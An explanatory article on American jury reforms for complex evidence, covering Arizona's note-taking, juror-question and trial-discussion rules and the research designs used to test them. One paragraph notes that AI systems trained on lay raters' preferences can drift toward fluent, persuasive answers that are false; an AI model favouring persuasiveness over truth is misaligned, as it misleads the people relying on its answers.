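# Jury trial reforms for complex evidence: what they are and whether they help jurors understand

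## What are jurors asked to do with technical evidence, and what did reformers want to change?

In a jury trial, ordinary citizens hear the evidence and decide the case. The United States uses juries in criminal cases, where the government accuses someone of a crime, and in civil cases, where one party sues another, usually for money. Most juries have six to twelve members, who need no training in law or science. Since the 1980s, some judges, lawyers and psychologists have tried to change trial procedure so that jurors can follow difficult evidence better. Their reforms let jurors take notes, submit written questions for witnesses, hear the law earlier and in plainer words, and discuss the testimony before the trial ends. Reforms that give jurors something to do besides listen are called active jury reforms. Arizona adopted the best-known set in 1995.

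### The ordinary trial

A trial begins with jury selection, in which the judge and the lawyers question prospective jurors and dismiss some of them. The lawyers then make opening statements. The side that brought the case (the plaintiff in a civil trial, the prosecution in a criminal one) calls its witnesses first. Its lawyer questions each witness, and the opposing lawyer then cross-examines the witness, asking questions meant to expose gaps, mistakes or bias. The other side calls its own witnesses in the same way. The lawyers then make closing arguments and the judge instructs the jury on the law, in an order that varies from court to court. Finally, the jury withdraws for deliberation, the private discussion that ends in a verdict. In the overwhelming American practice, as a Colorado trial judge describes it in *Civil Jury Trial Discussions in Colorado*, jurors may not discuss the evidence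 before deliberation, even with each other, and the judge typically reminds them of this several times, especially before recesses.

Technical evidence reaches the jury through expert witnesses, and each side normally finds its own. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) uses the example of lawsuits over the weed killer Roundup, whose users claimed that it had given them non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer. Experts testified about rodent experiments, epidemiological studies that compared people with and without the disease, and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Some juries found for the plaintiff and others for the manufacturer, Monsanto. One of the judges later wrote that there was credible evidence on both sides of the scientific debate. Jurors vary in how well prepared they are for such material. In a national survey that Hans cites, 60% of American adults could identify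 the value of a control group, and 50% could recognize a scientific hypothesis.

The timetable adds to the difficulty, because opposing experts may testify days or even weeks apart and jurors have to remember the first expert's account of a study until the second expert attacks it. Judges also traditionally explain the law at the end of the trial. A Roundup juror has to decide whether the product more likely than not caused the illness, but may not hear that standard explained in full until after all the evidence. Hans reports research which found that jurors build a running story as they listen, rather than simply adding up the points on each side, and that they readily accept what fits the story and sometimes disregard what does not. Some jurors may have built their story around a different question by the time the judge explains the legal one.

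Jurors face a logical problem as well as these practical ones. A court hears an expert only because the jurors lack the knowledge to settle the matter themselves, but when two experts disagree, the jurors need that same knowledge to choose between them. Learned Hand, a lawyer who later became a celebrated federal judge, raised this problem in a 1901 law review article that Hans quotes. He asked how a jury can judge between two statements that rest on experience "confessedly foreign in kind to their own."

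Giving the decision to a judge doesn't solve the problem, since few judges are scientists either. In a study that Hans cites, only 7.35% of federal judges had majored in science or technology at college. Hand may also have overstated how much jurors need to know. To apply a chemist's testimony to the dispute, a juror doesn't need to understand chemistry as well as the chemist does. The legal sociologist Richard Lempert, whose work Hans summarizes, reviewed thirteen complex trials that scholars or journalists had studied closely. The trials covered matters from trade secrets to polluted groundwater, and Lempert rated eleven of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible.

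In two cases with weaker verdicts, the jurors reasoned sensibly from what the lawyers and judge had given them, and the problem lay in how the trials were run. In a case about asbestosis, a lung disease, the plaintiffs' expert testified that the disease gets steadily worse, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jury awarded damages on the assumption that every plaintiff would end up as ill as the sickest of them. In the groundwater case, the jurors asked the judge what a question on their verdict form meant, got a confusing answer, guessed wrong and gave inconsistent replies, and the decision was thrown out. One scholar's ratings of thirteen trials cannot establish an error rate for juries in general.

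### Dann's case for the trial as a lesson

B. Michael Dann, a trial judge in Phoenix, Arizona, also argued in *"Learning Lessons" and "Speaking Rights"* (1993) that courts had made jurors passive and that passivity was making them worse at their work.

Dann begins with the earliest English jurors, who were neighbours summoned by the sheriff to declare the truth of a dispute from their own knowledge. If they did not know the facts, they went and found out, and they talked with the parties and with one another before the trial. The requirement of first-hand knowledge weakened from the late thirteenth century, and by the sixteenth the jury normally relied on sworn witnesses in court. Jurors still questioned witnesses without the judge's permission until, in Dann's account, they lost that freedom in a long struggle for control of the trial. Judges could imprison jurors whose verdict they strongly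 disagreed with, until a case in 1670 ended this. A professional class of trial lawyers also emerged, and with it came rules of evidence that limited what a jury could hear. The American colonies inherited the resulting passive jury. Dann argues that jurors became silent because of this struggle for power, and that nobody designed their silent role as the best way to find facts.

The second step draws on psychology and ordinary teaching. Few teachers would expect a class to sit silently for two weeks without taking notes or asking questions, and to learn only at the end what the exam covered. Dann wanted jurors to take notes, question witnesses and learn the relevant law at the start. He added two ideas that other writers had hardly discussed. He wanted jurors to be free to discuss the evidence among themselves during the trial, as long as they put off any decision on the outcome. If a jury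 seemed headed for deadlock, he wanted the judge to ask whether the court or the lawyers could help with the points of fact or law that divided it. He asked for field tests of both ideas, with control groups.

Dann expected resistance because he thought lawyers and judges distrusted juries and guarded their control of the courtroom. He may have been right, but a better objection is that a teacher has no stake in which answer the class reaches, while the advocates at a trial do, and the judge must favour neither side. A juror's question may fill a gap that one side had hoped to leave in the evidence, or suggest that the juror has already taken sides. Courts that have adopted reforms have mostly tried to address this worry by attaching conditions to what they permit, and these conditions are an essential part of each reform.

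### What Arizona adopted

In 1993 the Arizona Supreme Court set up a Committee on More Effective Use of Juries and made Dann its chairman. Its members were trial and appellate judges, lawyers, court administrators and former jurors. They drew on educational and psychological research and on what jurors told them, and published their report, *Jurors: The Power of 12*, in November 1994. Diamond, Vidmar and colleagues (2003), in *Juror Discussions During Civil Trials*, count 55 recommendations in it, 28 of them on trial procedure. The Supreme Court adopted 13 through changes to its rules.

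The main reforms to trial procedure, in the report and in later proposals, are these:

- Jurors may take notes during the testimony and use them in deliberation.
- Jurors may hand in written questions for a witness, which the judge reviews and, if they are proper, puts to the witness.
- Each juror receives a notebook with such things as key exhibits, the experts' slides, a glossary and a witness list.
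- In pre-instruction, the judge explains the relevant law before the jurors hear any evidence.
- Plain-language instructions put the law in ordinary words and simple sentences.
- Each juror gets a written copy of the instructions that the judge reads aloud.
- The judge gives the final instructions before the closing arguments, so that the lawyers can tie the evidence to the law.
- In trial discussion, jurors talk about the evidence among themselves during recesses, before deliberation begins.
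- A checklist leads jurors through the expert evidence with a series of yes-or-no questions.
- The judge schedules the opposing experts back to back, so that jurors can compare them while both are fresh.

Before the reforms, Arizona jurors could already take notes, and judges had given preliminary instructions for many years. The committee wanted those instructions in writing, in plain English and specific to the case, with definitions of technical terms and the elements of each claim or charge (the separate points that a party must prove). Because part of the package was already in place, comparing Arizona's trials before and after the change would understate what the full package might do in a court that had none of these practices.

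The proposal to let jurors discuss the evidence during the trial was the most disputed. The committee proposed it for both civil and criminal trials, but the Arizona Supreme Court accepted it only for civil trials. Under the 1995 rule, jurors may discuss the evidence only in the jury room, during recesses, when all of them are present, and they must reserve judgment about the outcome until deliberation starts. A judge may limit or forbid the discussions for good cause. The Arizona courts also supported an experiment to test the rule's effects.

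Brutinel and Thumma (2023), in *Preliminary Instructions Can Boost Participation*, describe practices that Arizona has used in both civil and criminal trials since 1996. Jurors receive spoken and written instructions at the start and end of the trial, may take notes, and may submit written questions for witnesses. Judges give the final instructions before closing arguments. Brutinel, then Arizona's chief justice, and Thumma, a judge on its court of appeals, report that Arizonans no longer think of these practices as innovations. Their report is good evidence that judges can accept the reforms, but it doesn't measure what jurors understood.

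### How far the reforms have spread

Most jury reform techniques are left to the trial judge's discretion, so the number of states that permit one does not show how often jurors encounter it. The National Center for State Courts' *2007 State-of-the-States Survey of Jury Improvement Efforts* was the first attempt at a full national picture, and it therefore asked about individual trials. It covered local jury operations in 1,396 state court jurisdictions and courtroom practice in 11,752 state and federal jury trials held between 2002 and 2006. Mize and Hannaford-Agor wrote in the summary of the results that, until then, they and their colleagues had little idea how often judges used their discretion. The Center's updated *State of the States survey of jury improvement efforts*, with data from 2018 to 2023, records a significant decline in jury trials since 2007, which the pandemic accelerated.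 Any gains the reforms have made therefore apply to a smaller number of trials.

The American Bar Association, the main national body of lawyers, first approved a set of principles for jury trials in 2005. *ABA Releases Revised "Principles for Jury & Jury Trials"*, from the National Center for State Courts, reported the publication of a revised version, dated 2023, in the spring of 2024. The principles bind no court, but they show what a broad committee of judges, lawyers and scholars would endorse. The American Bar Association's *Principles for Juries and Jury Trials* (2023) are more cautious about reforms that give jurors a more active part in the trial. The Association recommends that courts let jurors take notes in every trial, instruct them in plain language with a written copy for each, and supply notebooks in appropriate cases. It says jurors in civil cases should ordinarily be free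 to submit questions, but in criminal cases the judge should first weigh the reasons why many courts have discouraged them. The Association says only that jurors "may" be allowed to discuss the evidence during the trial, and only in civil cases.

The Association also describes how courts should handle a juror's question. The judge shows it to the lawyers out of the jury's hearing, and they may object or suggest changes. If the judge approves the question, the judge is the preferred person to ask it under the commentary, so that jurors do not see one side's lawyer as their ally. Both sides may then follow up. If the judge refuses, the judge should tell jurors that rules of evidence sometimes exclude a question and that they should read nothing into the refusal. Most of the older fears about juror questions, such as lost neutrality and long delays, are about a looser practice in which jurors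 speak up in open court.

State rules differ on the same points. California judges must let jurors take notes in all civil and criminal trials and should let them submit written questions, according to California Courts' *Jury Trial Procedures*. Arizona's current civil rules still let jurors submit questions, subject to the lawyers' objections and the judge's power to limit questions for good cause. In Colorado, jurors in district court civil trials have been allowed by default since 2010 to discuss the evidence during the trial, and a judge who forbids it must give specific reasons. North Dakota also allows these discussions, and in the District of Columbia the trial judge decides. Massachusetts allows them only in civil cases and only if every party consents.

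Criminal jurors are still generally not allowed to discuss a case before deliberations. In 2002, Anderson's *Let Jurors Talk* reported that no jurisdiction had a rule authorizing them to do so. Indiana now has a rule that covers both civil and criminal trials, and it is the only state that the Colorado judge's article names as having taken that step. Arizona, where the idea began, has not extended it to criminal trials, and Brutinel and Thumma do not list discussion among the practices common to its civil and criminal trials. Part of the reason is probably the order of the evidence. Colorado judges who have forbidden discussion in a civil case did so because they thought it would favour the plaintiff, who presents first. In a criminal trial, it could likewise favour the prosecution, which presents first, and the defendant may go to prison.

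### The same puzzle for people who rate AI outputs

Developers of AI systems face a version of Hand's puzzle when they ask people to judge the systems' outputs. A rater may score a single output, such as an answer to a medical question or a piece of computer code, often against a rubric (a list of stated criteria), or may pick the better of two outputs for the same request. In training, developers commonly use many such choices to build a second model that predicts which output a rater would prefer, and then adjust the first system so that its outputs score well on that prediction. In testing, they use ratings to compare systems. Many raters are lay people in the subject they are judging, and a fluent, confident answer can be wrong in ways that only a specialist would notice. If raters prefer it anyway, training pushes the system towards persuasive answers, whether or not they are true. Most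 rating work involves no opposing expert, cross-examination or deliberation, but raters can often look things up, which jurors must not do.

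## How can a study show that jurors understood more?

To show that a reform helps jurors follow the evidence, a researcher has to compare jurors who had it with similar jurors who did not, and find out what each group understood. Both steps are hard in a real courthouse and fairly easy in a laboratory, but jurors in a laboratory know that their verdict has no real consequences.

### Real trials and simulated trials

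A field experiment randomly assigns real trials to run with or without a reform. If judges chose instead, they would probably allow note-taking mostly in long, difficult cases, and jurors who took notes might then report more confusion simply because their trials were harder. Dann and Hans (2004), in *Recent Evaluative Research on Jury Trial Innovations*, consider field experiments close to ideal in theory, but note that they are rare and that some judges are reluctant to let chance decide how they run a trial.

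Random assignment evens out differences between cases only when there are many trials. One courtroom may hear a two-day dispute over a car accident while the next hears three weeks of medical testimony, and with a few dozen trials, chance can easily put most of the hard cases in one group. The variety of cases also makes it hard to test what jurors understood, because a researcher would need a new test for every trial, with an answer key for evidence that the parties dispute. Field researchers have mostly used questionnaires instead. In the Arizona experiment on trial discussion, which covered about 160 civil trials, jurors rated their own understanding.

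In a mock jury experiment, volunteers watch or read the same trial, and the researcher randomly chooses who gets the reform. Everyone can take the same test, and any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the reform. But these experiments differ from real trials. Mock trials are short, so they are unlikely to show the benefit of a reform that helps people remember three weeks of testimony. Some experiments use college students, and some save money by testing individuals who never deliberate.

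A study that skips deliberation can mislead, because a relation measured among individuals can be a poor guide to how juries will behave. Lovis-McMahon (2015), in *Multilevel Potential Outcome Models for Causal Inference in Jury Research*, reanalysed a mock trial about a worker with lung cancer, in which 720 adults deliberated in juries of six and another 322 decided alone. Among members of the same jury, those who thought the plaintiff less selfish favoured him somewhat more. The same link was nearly four times as steep between jury averages as within juries.

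Much of the published support for the reforms comes from pilot programmes rather than experiments. In a pilot, a court tries a reform and then surveys the participants. A New Jersey committee that let jurors put questions to witnesses in 127 civil trials concluded that no study of actual trials could test the idea in a scientifically reliable way, and relied on questionnaires. That was too pessimistic, because researchers had already randomly assigned real trials to allow or forbid notes and questions. Dann and Hans recommend using every method and looking for findings on which the methods agree. This is sensible as long as the methods measure the same thing, but surveys of juror satisfaction, however many there are, do not measure what jurors learned.

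### What counts as understanding

Suppose an expert testifies that the defendant's DNA matches DNA from the crime scene, and that 1% of people picked at random would also match. Researchers could use several methods to measure how a reform affects jurors' understanding of this evidence.

| Measure | What the researcher might ask | What a good result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction | Did you like being able to take notes? | Whether the juror learned anything |
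| Self-report | Did your notes help you understand the DNA evidence? | Whether the juror is right about that |
| Recall | What figure did the expert give? | Whether the juror knows what it means |
| Comprehension score | Does the figure mean that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty? | Whether the juror would use the knowledge in weighing the case |
| Ability to apply | How strong is the case if there is no other evidence? | Whether the rest of the jury would agree |
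| Verdict | Guilty or not guilty? | Why the jury chose it |

The rows run from the weakest evidence of comprehension to the strongest, except for the last row, the verdict. It matters most to the parties, but a jury can reach a sound verdict for a bad reason, and a jury that understood everything may still have to decide which of two witnesses to believe.

The correct answer to the question about 99% is no. Answering yes is the prosecutor's fallacy, which Hans describes as a common mistake. In a city with 100,000 possible culprits, about 1,000 would match, so the DNA alone would leave the defendant as one of about 1,000 candidates. A juror can remember the expert's figure and still get this wrong, so better recall doesn't by itself show better comprehension.

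Self-reports look even weaker when researchers check them against a test. McKimmie, Antrobus and Baguley, in *Objective and subjective comprehension of jury instructions in criminal trials*, surveyed people who had just served on criminal juries in Brisbane, Australia. Two-thirds said they had understood the judge's explanation of "beyond reasonable doubt" very much, the top point on a seven-point scale, but only 13 of the 33 could explain the phrase correctly in their own words. Twenty of the 33 correctly explained the burden of proof (the rule that the prosecution has to prove its case). Seven of the other 13 wrote nothing, and some of them may have known the answer. The survey is tiny and had a response rate of about 22%, so its percentages are rough. The same gap appears in larger studies, though. McKimmie and colleagues cite a New South Wales survey in which 94.9% of real jurors said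 they understood the instructions mostly or completely, and laboratory work suggesting that jurors may understand only half of what the judge tells them.

Dann, Hans and others tested several of the reforms in a mock jury experiment on DNA evidence. Almost 75% of the jurors who could question the experts said that it helped them understand the evidence, but their scores on factual questions were no better than those of other jurors.

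Feeling that they understand may also affect how jurors judge a case. In the Brisbane survey, jurors who felt they had understood the instructions better also had a more favorable view of the prosecution's case. McKimmie and colleagues suggest that jurors who feel sure of the rules may think less hard and become certain sooner. It is equally possible that jurors who found the case clear found everything about the trial clear. If McKimmie and colleagues are right, a reform that raised jurors' confidence without improving their knowledge would do harm.

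Tests of knowledge are imperfect because a juror who explains an instruction in his or her own words may be repeating it from memory, and a juror taking a multiple-choice test can guess. Other researchers therefore look at whether jurors apply what they were told. They change something in the trial that should matter to anyone who understood, and see whether it affects jurors' judgments. Hans describes an experiment in which Lora Levett and Margaret Bull Kovera gave community members a summary of a case in which the defence expert relied on either good or poor research. Some participants also heard from an opposing expert. If the opposing expert had taught them to judge research, they should have become more sceptical of only the poor research, but they became more sceptical of both. If the experiment had included only the poor research, the opposing expert would have appeared to help. This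 approach can also mislead, because a juror may understand an instruction and decide not to follow it.

### Why agreement with the judge can stay flat

Many cases have no single correct verdict, so researchers often ask the judge to write down the verdict he or she would have given and count how often the jury's matches it. The classic study, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966), found agreement in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil trials. *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases*, a partial replication with trials from almost fifty years later, found essentially the same rate.

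Agreement between judge and jury is a bad measure of whether a reform helped jurors understand, mainly because most disagreements don't seem to come from confusion. Hans reports that judges and juries disagree about as often in simple trials as in complex ones, and mostly where the evidence would support either verdict. Farrell and Givelber (2010) note in *Liberation Reconsidered* that in criminal cases the jury is the more lenient one in the overwhelming majority of disagreements. Kalven and Zeisel thought that close evidence freed jurors to act on values outside the law, and juries may also demand more proof than judges do. No glossary or notebook would change either tendency. Hans reasonably takes the pattern as reassurance about juries, but it also means that the agreement rate would hardly change if a reform did improve comprehension.

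The rate at which judges and juries agree reveals little about whether a reform improved jurors' understanding. In a hypothetical 100 trials, judge and jury disagree in 22, and 5 of those disagreements come from jurors misunderstanding the evidence. If a reform prevents 2 of the 5, agreement rises from 78% to 80%. In an experiment with 160 trials, half of them with the reform, the margin of error on that comparison is about 13 percentage points either way, so the gain would be too small to detect. The reform might even lower agreement in some trials, because judges misunderstand science too, and a jury that understood an expert better than the judge did could disagree with the judge.

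### Jurors who deliberate together

If one member of an eight-person jury correctly explains what a control group is, all eight may get that question right. In another jury, a confident member may talk everyone into the same mistake. Jurors' answers after deliberation are therefore not independent, and a researcher who treats them as if they were will overstate how much the experiment has shown about the reform.

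Statisticians measure the problem with the intraclass correlation, which in this setting is the share of all the variation in answers that comes from differences between juries. At 0, jurors in the same jury are no more alike than strangers. At 1, they all answer identically. The correlation and the size of the jury give the design effect, the factor by which the researcher has to shrink the sample:

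design effect = 1 + (jurors per jury − 1) × intraclass correlation

If the correlation within juries is 0.1, the design effect for juries of eight is 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7. Ten such juries have 80 jurors, who provide as much information as about 47 independent people (80 ÷ 1.7). Recruiting more juries helps more than enlarging them. With 120 jurors, fifteen juries of eight provide as much information as about 71 independent people, and ten juries of twelve only about 57.

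Adjusting for the similarity of scores within a jury can decide whether a result counts as a finding. In a hypothetical study, 80 jurors have notebooks and 80 do not, with ten juries of eight in each group. Scores on a ten-question test typically vary by two points from juror to juror, and the jurors with notebooks score 0.7 points higher on average. If the analysis treats all 160 jurors as independent, the margin of error is about 0.6 points and the gain looks statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so large. Including the design effect, which accounts for jurors on the same jury tending to score alike, raises the margin to about 0.8 points, and the gain is no longer statistically significant.

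In the lung cancer trial, Lovis-McMahon found correlations within juries of 0.084 for jurors' view of the plaintiff and 0.045 for a score that combined each juror's verdict with their confidence in it. The 720 jurors were therefore equivalent to about 500 independent jurors on the first measure and 578 on the second. He also criticised a 2015 experiment on pretrial publicity, in which Christine Ruva and Christina Guenther put 320 people into 60 groups and then ignored the grouping in part of their analysis. The reported correlation for guilty verdicts was 0.38, which would make the 320 people equivalent to about 121 independent ones. That is a worst case, because Lovis-McMahon applied the verdict correlation to a different measure. The correlation for factual knowledge may be higher than 0.05, because jurors spend much of their deliberation explaining facts to each other. The same caution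 applies to the DNA experiment, which had 480 jurors in 60 juries.

Wright, Strubler and Vallano (2011) also warn, in *Statistical Technique for Juror and Research*, that the basic methods psychologists learn are inappropriate for much juror and jury data.

### Offered a reform, or used it

A judge can permit notes but can't make jurors take them. Researchers can therefore compare everyone who was allowed to take notes with everyone who wasn't, or compare only the jurors who took notes with the rest. The second comparison loses the benefit of random assignment, because jurors decide for themselves whether to take notes. In the DNA experiment, jurors with more formal education were more likely to take notes, and those who had taken more science and mathematics courses were more likely to ask questions. Hans reports that the better-educated jurors in that experiment also understood the evidence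 better before deliberation.

Comparing jurors who took notes with jurors who chose not to can show a benefit even if notes do nothing. Suppose half of the jurors are well educated and score 8 out of 10 with or without notes, and the other half score 6 either way. Among 100 jurors allowed to take notes, 40 of the well educated and 20 of the others do so. The note-takers average 7.3 and the rest average 6.5, because a larger share of the note-takers is well educated. A study can avoid this error by comparing all 100 with 100 similar jurors who were not allowed to take notes. Both groups average 7.0, which correctly shows no effect.

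Comparing everyone who was offered the chance to take notes with everyone who wasn't understates the effect of taking them. If notes added a point for each person who took them, and 60% did, the whole group's average would rise by only 0.6. A researcher can divide 0.6 by 60% to recover the full point, provided the offer does nothing for people who don't take it up. In a jury this is doubtful, since a note-taker can read out an expert's figures to everybody else during deliberation. The assumption fails altogether for questions to witnesses, because one juror asks and the whole jury hears the answer, so it makes more sense there to compare whole juries.

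### When a study finds no difference

Courts have been misled by null results before. In the 1970s, the US Supreme Court accepted that civil juries of six and of twelve reach the same results, and cited studies of real verdicts as convincing evidence. *Six-Member and Twelve-Member Juries* describes a study of over 650 civil cases in New Jersey, in which the rates at which the two kinds of jury found for the plaintiff differed by less than two percentage points. But the lawyers had chosen the jury size in each case, so the two sets of cases may not have been comparable. Even if jury size had been assigned at random, the margin of error would have been nearly 8 points either way, so the figures would have been compatible with a true difference of 8 or 9 points.

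*Uncovering "Nondiscernible" Differences* argues that typical studies of real verdicts would be unlikely to detect an effect of jury size, however well they controlled for other explanations. This would make sense if jury size could affect only close cases. For example, if one case in five is close and jury size changes the result in a third of those, the overall verdict rate would move by less than 7 points even if every change went the same way. If some went each way, it might not move at all.

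Small studies of comprehension have the same problem. McKimmie and colleagues calculated that they needed 46 jurors to have a good chance of detecting even a strong correlation, but they had 33. A finding of "no significant difference" from a study that size is very weak evidence that there was no effect. In the notebook example, the 0.7-point gain came with a margin of 0.8, so the true effect could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.5 points out of ten. A court that took this as proof that notebooks don't work might give up a large improvement.

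To claim that a reform makes no difference, a researcher has to state beforehand how small a gain would be too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything bigger. If the limit is half a point on the ten-question test, ten juries per group would be too few. Ruling out a half-point gain would take nearly thirty juries per group, even if the two groups scored the same.

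## What happened in real trials when jurors could take notes and question witnesses?

A juror's question reaches the witness only after the judge and both sides' lawyers have seen it. Arizona's procedure is the best documented, because Diamond, Rose and colleagues analysed every question that jurors submitted in 50 filmed civil trials there (*Juror Questions During Trial*, 2006). At the start of the trial, the judge tells jurors to write a question down, leave it unsigned and give it to the bailiff, the court officer who looks after them, during a recess. If the witness is about to leave the stand, the juror should signal instead. The judge also checks whether jurors have questions after each witness. The lawyers then read the questions, usually at a sidebar (a conference at the judge's bench, out of the jury's hearing), and either side may object.

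The judge applies the same rules of evidence to jurors' questions as to lawyers' questions, and can reword a question so that it complies. When one juror asked whether an injured woman's stamina had returned to its old level, the judge added "based on your observation of her" so that the witness could properly answer. The judge reads a permitted question aloud, the witness replies, and the lawyers may ask follow-up questions. In the 50 trials, the whole process took an average of 33.6 minutes per trial, or about a minute and a half per hour of trial. Sidebars took up nearly half of that time.

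Judges allowed an answer to 632 of the 829 questions (76%). They refused every question about insurance or lawyers' fees, since the rules of evidence bar testimony about insurance in most situations. Some refused questions were sensible. Jurors in car accident cases, for example, wanted to know which driver had received a police citation, but the rules may keep that from them too, partly because jurors could adopt the officer's opinion instead of forming their own.

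The judge tells jurors in advance not to guess why a question went unasked or what the answer might have been. *Juror Questions* (Krebel, 2012) summarizes a separate analysis of how jurors in the same trials reacted to refused questions. They usually did not discuss them, and only 4% of their reactions were negative, although judges acknowledged the refusal in court less than a third of the time. Krebel is a jury consultant who urges lawyers to embrace juror questions, but this evidence comes from recordings of the jury room, so it doesn't depend on jurors admitting that they felt slighted.

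Courts worry more about neutrality. Diamond and colleagues quote a 1995 federal appeals decision warning that jurors who formulate questions may settle on a view before hearing all the facts. Nebraska's highest court had ruled out juror questions in civil and criminal trials. Diamond and colleagues also cite a national survey of recent jury trials, in which judges and lawyers reported that jurors could submit questions in 15% of state trials and 11% of federal ones.

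### The two randomized experiments

The psychologists Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod ran two experiments in real trials on letting jurors take notes and question witnesses. The first covered 34 civil and 33 criminal trials in Wisconsin's circuit courts (Heuer and Penrod, 1988, *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*). The second covered 75 civil and 85 criminal trials, with 103 judges, in state and federal courts across 33 states (Heuer and Penrod, 1994, *Trial Complexity*).

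Both experiments had the same design, which Heuer and Penrod (1996) describe in *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking*. Each judge who agreed to take part received a packet with instructions for his or her next jury trial. Heuer and Penrod had randomly assigned that trial to one of four groups, in which the judge allowed both notes and questions, only notes, only questions, or neither. Judges who followed the packet therefore could not save the new procedures for hard cases. The packet also contained questionnaires for the judge, the lawyers and the jurors to fill in after the trial, and advice on running the procedures. In the second experiment, 94% of the judges and 81% of the jurors returned their questionnaires.

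Crossing the two reforms in this way lets a researcher test each one on the full set of trials and see whether the two work better together. If the four groups in the second experiment were equal in size, 80 trials allowed notes and 80 did not, and the same 160 trials also divided into 80 with questions and 80 without.

Jurors asked few questions. Krebel reports averages of 2.3 to 5.1 questions per trial in the two experiments, or less than one per hour. Most jurors who could take notes did so. The table shows what Heuer and Penrod found about the main benefits supporters claimed and the harms opponents feared.

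| Reform | Claimed benefit or feared harm | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes | Jurors remember the evidence better | No gain, either in trials that allowed notes or among the jurors who took them |
| Notes | Jurors are more satisfied | A gain in Wisconsin, but none in the 1996 summary of both experiments |
| Notes | Writing distracts jurors or wastes time | No sign of either |
| Notes | Jurors write down an inaccurate record | The notes were accurate |
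| Notes | Note-takers dominate the deliberation | No sign of it |
| Notes | Notes favour the side that presents first | No sign of it |
| Questions | Jurors understand the facts and issues better | A gain, on jurors' own ratings |
| Questions | Jurors have fewer doubts about the testimony | A gain |
| Questions | Questions help to get at the truth | No gain |
| Questions | Lawyers learn what they need to explain | Some feedback in Wisconsin, but no alerts to particular issues in the 1996 summary |
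| Questions | Jurors, lawyers and judges are more satisfied | No gain |
| Questions | Jurors ask improper questions | Judges and lawyers said they did not |
| Questions | Jurors resent a refusal or read something into it | No sign of it |
| Questions | Jurors take sides, or give the answers to their own questions too much weight | No sign of it |
| Questions | Lawyers lose control of their case | Lawyers said they did not |

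The gain in understanding matters most here, but it was measured by jurors' own ratings, not by a comprehension test. Jurors who could submit questions rated themselves as better informed than jurors who could not. They also thought the lawyers and judge had questioned witnesses more thoroughly, and were more confident that they had enough information to reach a verdict. In a later experiment on 239 criminal trials in Colorado, which Diamond and colleagues cite, jurors who could ask questions were also more likely to report that they had enough information to decide correctly.

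Random assignment makes the self-reports more useful than they would be in a pilot programme. Jurors rated how well informed they were, without having to guess what difference the questions had made, and Heuer and Penrod compared the ratings of the two groups. The gap between the groups therefore probably reflects a real effect on how informed jurors felt, but it may not reflect an effect on what they knew. A judge who invites questions after each witness signals to jurors that the court wants them to follow the evidence, and some may feel better informed as a result, even if nobody on the jury asks anything.

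The study found no gain in recall from notes, but this is weak evidence that notes don't help, because one questionnaire had to cover 160 different trials and could hardly test memory for the evidence in each. Jurors who chose to take notes showed no advantage either, even though that kind of comparison would normally make notes look more helpful than they are.

The evidence on harm is more convincing about lawyers' strategy than about jurors' neutrality. Lawyers know whether a juror's question brought out something they had deliberately left out, and they said this did not happen. Judges and lawyers whose trials had allowed juror questions also favoured them more than those whose trials had not, which is notable in a group with good reason to complain. Jurors are less reliable on their own neutrality, because a juror who took sides early may not notice it or may not want to say so.

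A bias in the verdicts would be hard to detect in a sample of this size. If each side wins about half the time, the margin of error on the difference in win rates is about 15 percentage points with 80 trials in each group, and over 20 for the 85 criminal trials alone. If questions raised the conviction rate by 5 points, which would matter a great deal to defendants, these experiments would almost certainly have missed it. Heuer and Penrod's conclusion that courts should seriously consider both procedures seems fair, but finding no evidence of harm is still consistent with a wide range of possible harms.

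### What the second experiment found about complex trials

Supporters of the reforms mostly have difficult cases in mind, so it matters whether the procedures help more in complex trials. Heuer and Penrod used the judges' answers in the second experiment to identify three separate components of trial complexity: the complexity of the evidence, the complexity of the law, and the quantity of information. A long trial about a simple traffic accident, for example, might score high on quantity but low on the other two.

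None of the three components was significantly related to how often judge and jury agreed on the verdict. Each affected jurors' assessment of the trial in its own way, but none affected how satisfied judges or jurors were with the verdict. As the previous section explained, agreement is too crude a measure to reveal much about comprehension. The result does count against the idea that complexity makes juries erratic, because agreement should have dropped in the complex trials if confused juries had been guessing.

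Juror questions helped jurors most with complex law and complex evidence. This is the two experiments' most relevant finding for expert testimony, and it is plausible, because a juror who doesn't know what an expert means by a term can ask. Questions would help less in a trial that is merely long, where jurors have too much to remember but nothing in particular to ask about. However, this finding also rests on what jurors said about the trial, and a difference between kinds of trial is harder to establish with 160 trials than the overall effect of questions.

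Special verdict forms, on which the jury answers specific questions instead of just naming the winner, also seemed to help jurors. They helped more than having the judge comment on or summarize the evidence, or rely on standard printed instructions. However, Heuer and Penrod randomly assigned only notes and questions. Judges who used special verdict forms, and their cases, may have differed from the others in other ways, so this result is more a lead for further research than a finding.

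### The Seventh Circuit project

The largest later test of these ideas in federal courts had a much weaker design. The Seventh Circuit Bar Association organized it in the federal circuit covering Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, using procedures from the American Bar Association's jury principles. The association's *Seventh Circuit American Jury Project* (2008) reports on 50 jury trials held between October 2005 and April 2008, with questionnaires from 22 judges, 86 lawyers and 434 jurors. The project left out note-taking and notebooks because judges in the circuit already used them so widely that testing seemed pointless.

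The judges had agreed to take part and chose which procedures to use in each trial, so nothing was assigned at random. Judges imposed time limits in only seven trials, which the Seventh Circuit Bar Association interpreted as a sign that they were reluctant to set limits. In the first phase, which covered 38 trials, judges could choose from seven procedures. The second phase had 12 trials and only four procedures, which the organizers kept partly because participants in the first phase had liked them.

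After each trial, judges and lawyers said whether a procedure had increased, decreased or not affected the fairness and efficiency of the trial, the jurors' understanding and their own satisfaction. Jurors who had been allowed to ask questions rated the effect on the same four things as helpful, harmful or neutral. The results on questions, early instructions and lawyers' interim statements are all opinions of this kind, and none come from testing what jurors understood about the evidence or the law. Jurors rated the complexity of the evidence at 3.9 on average on a seven-point scale, so the trials were not especially technical.

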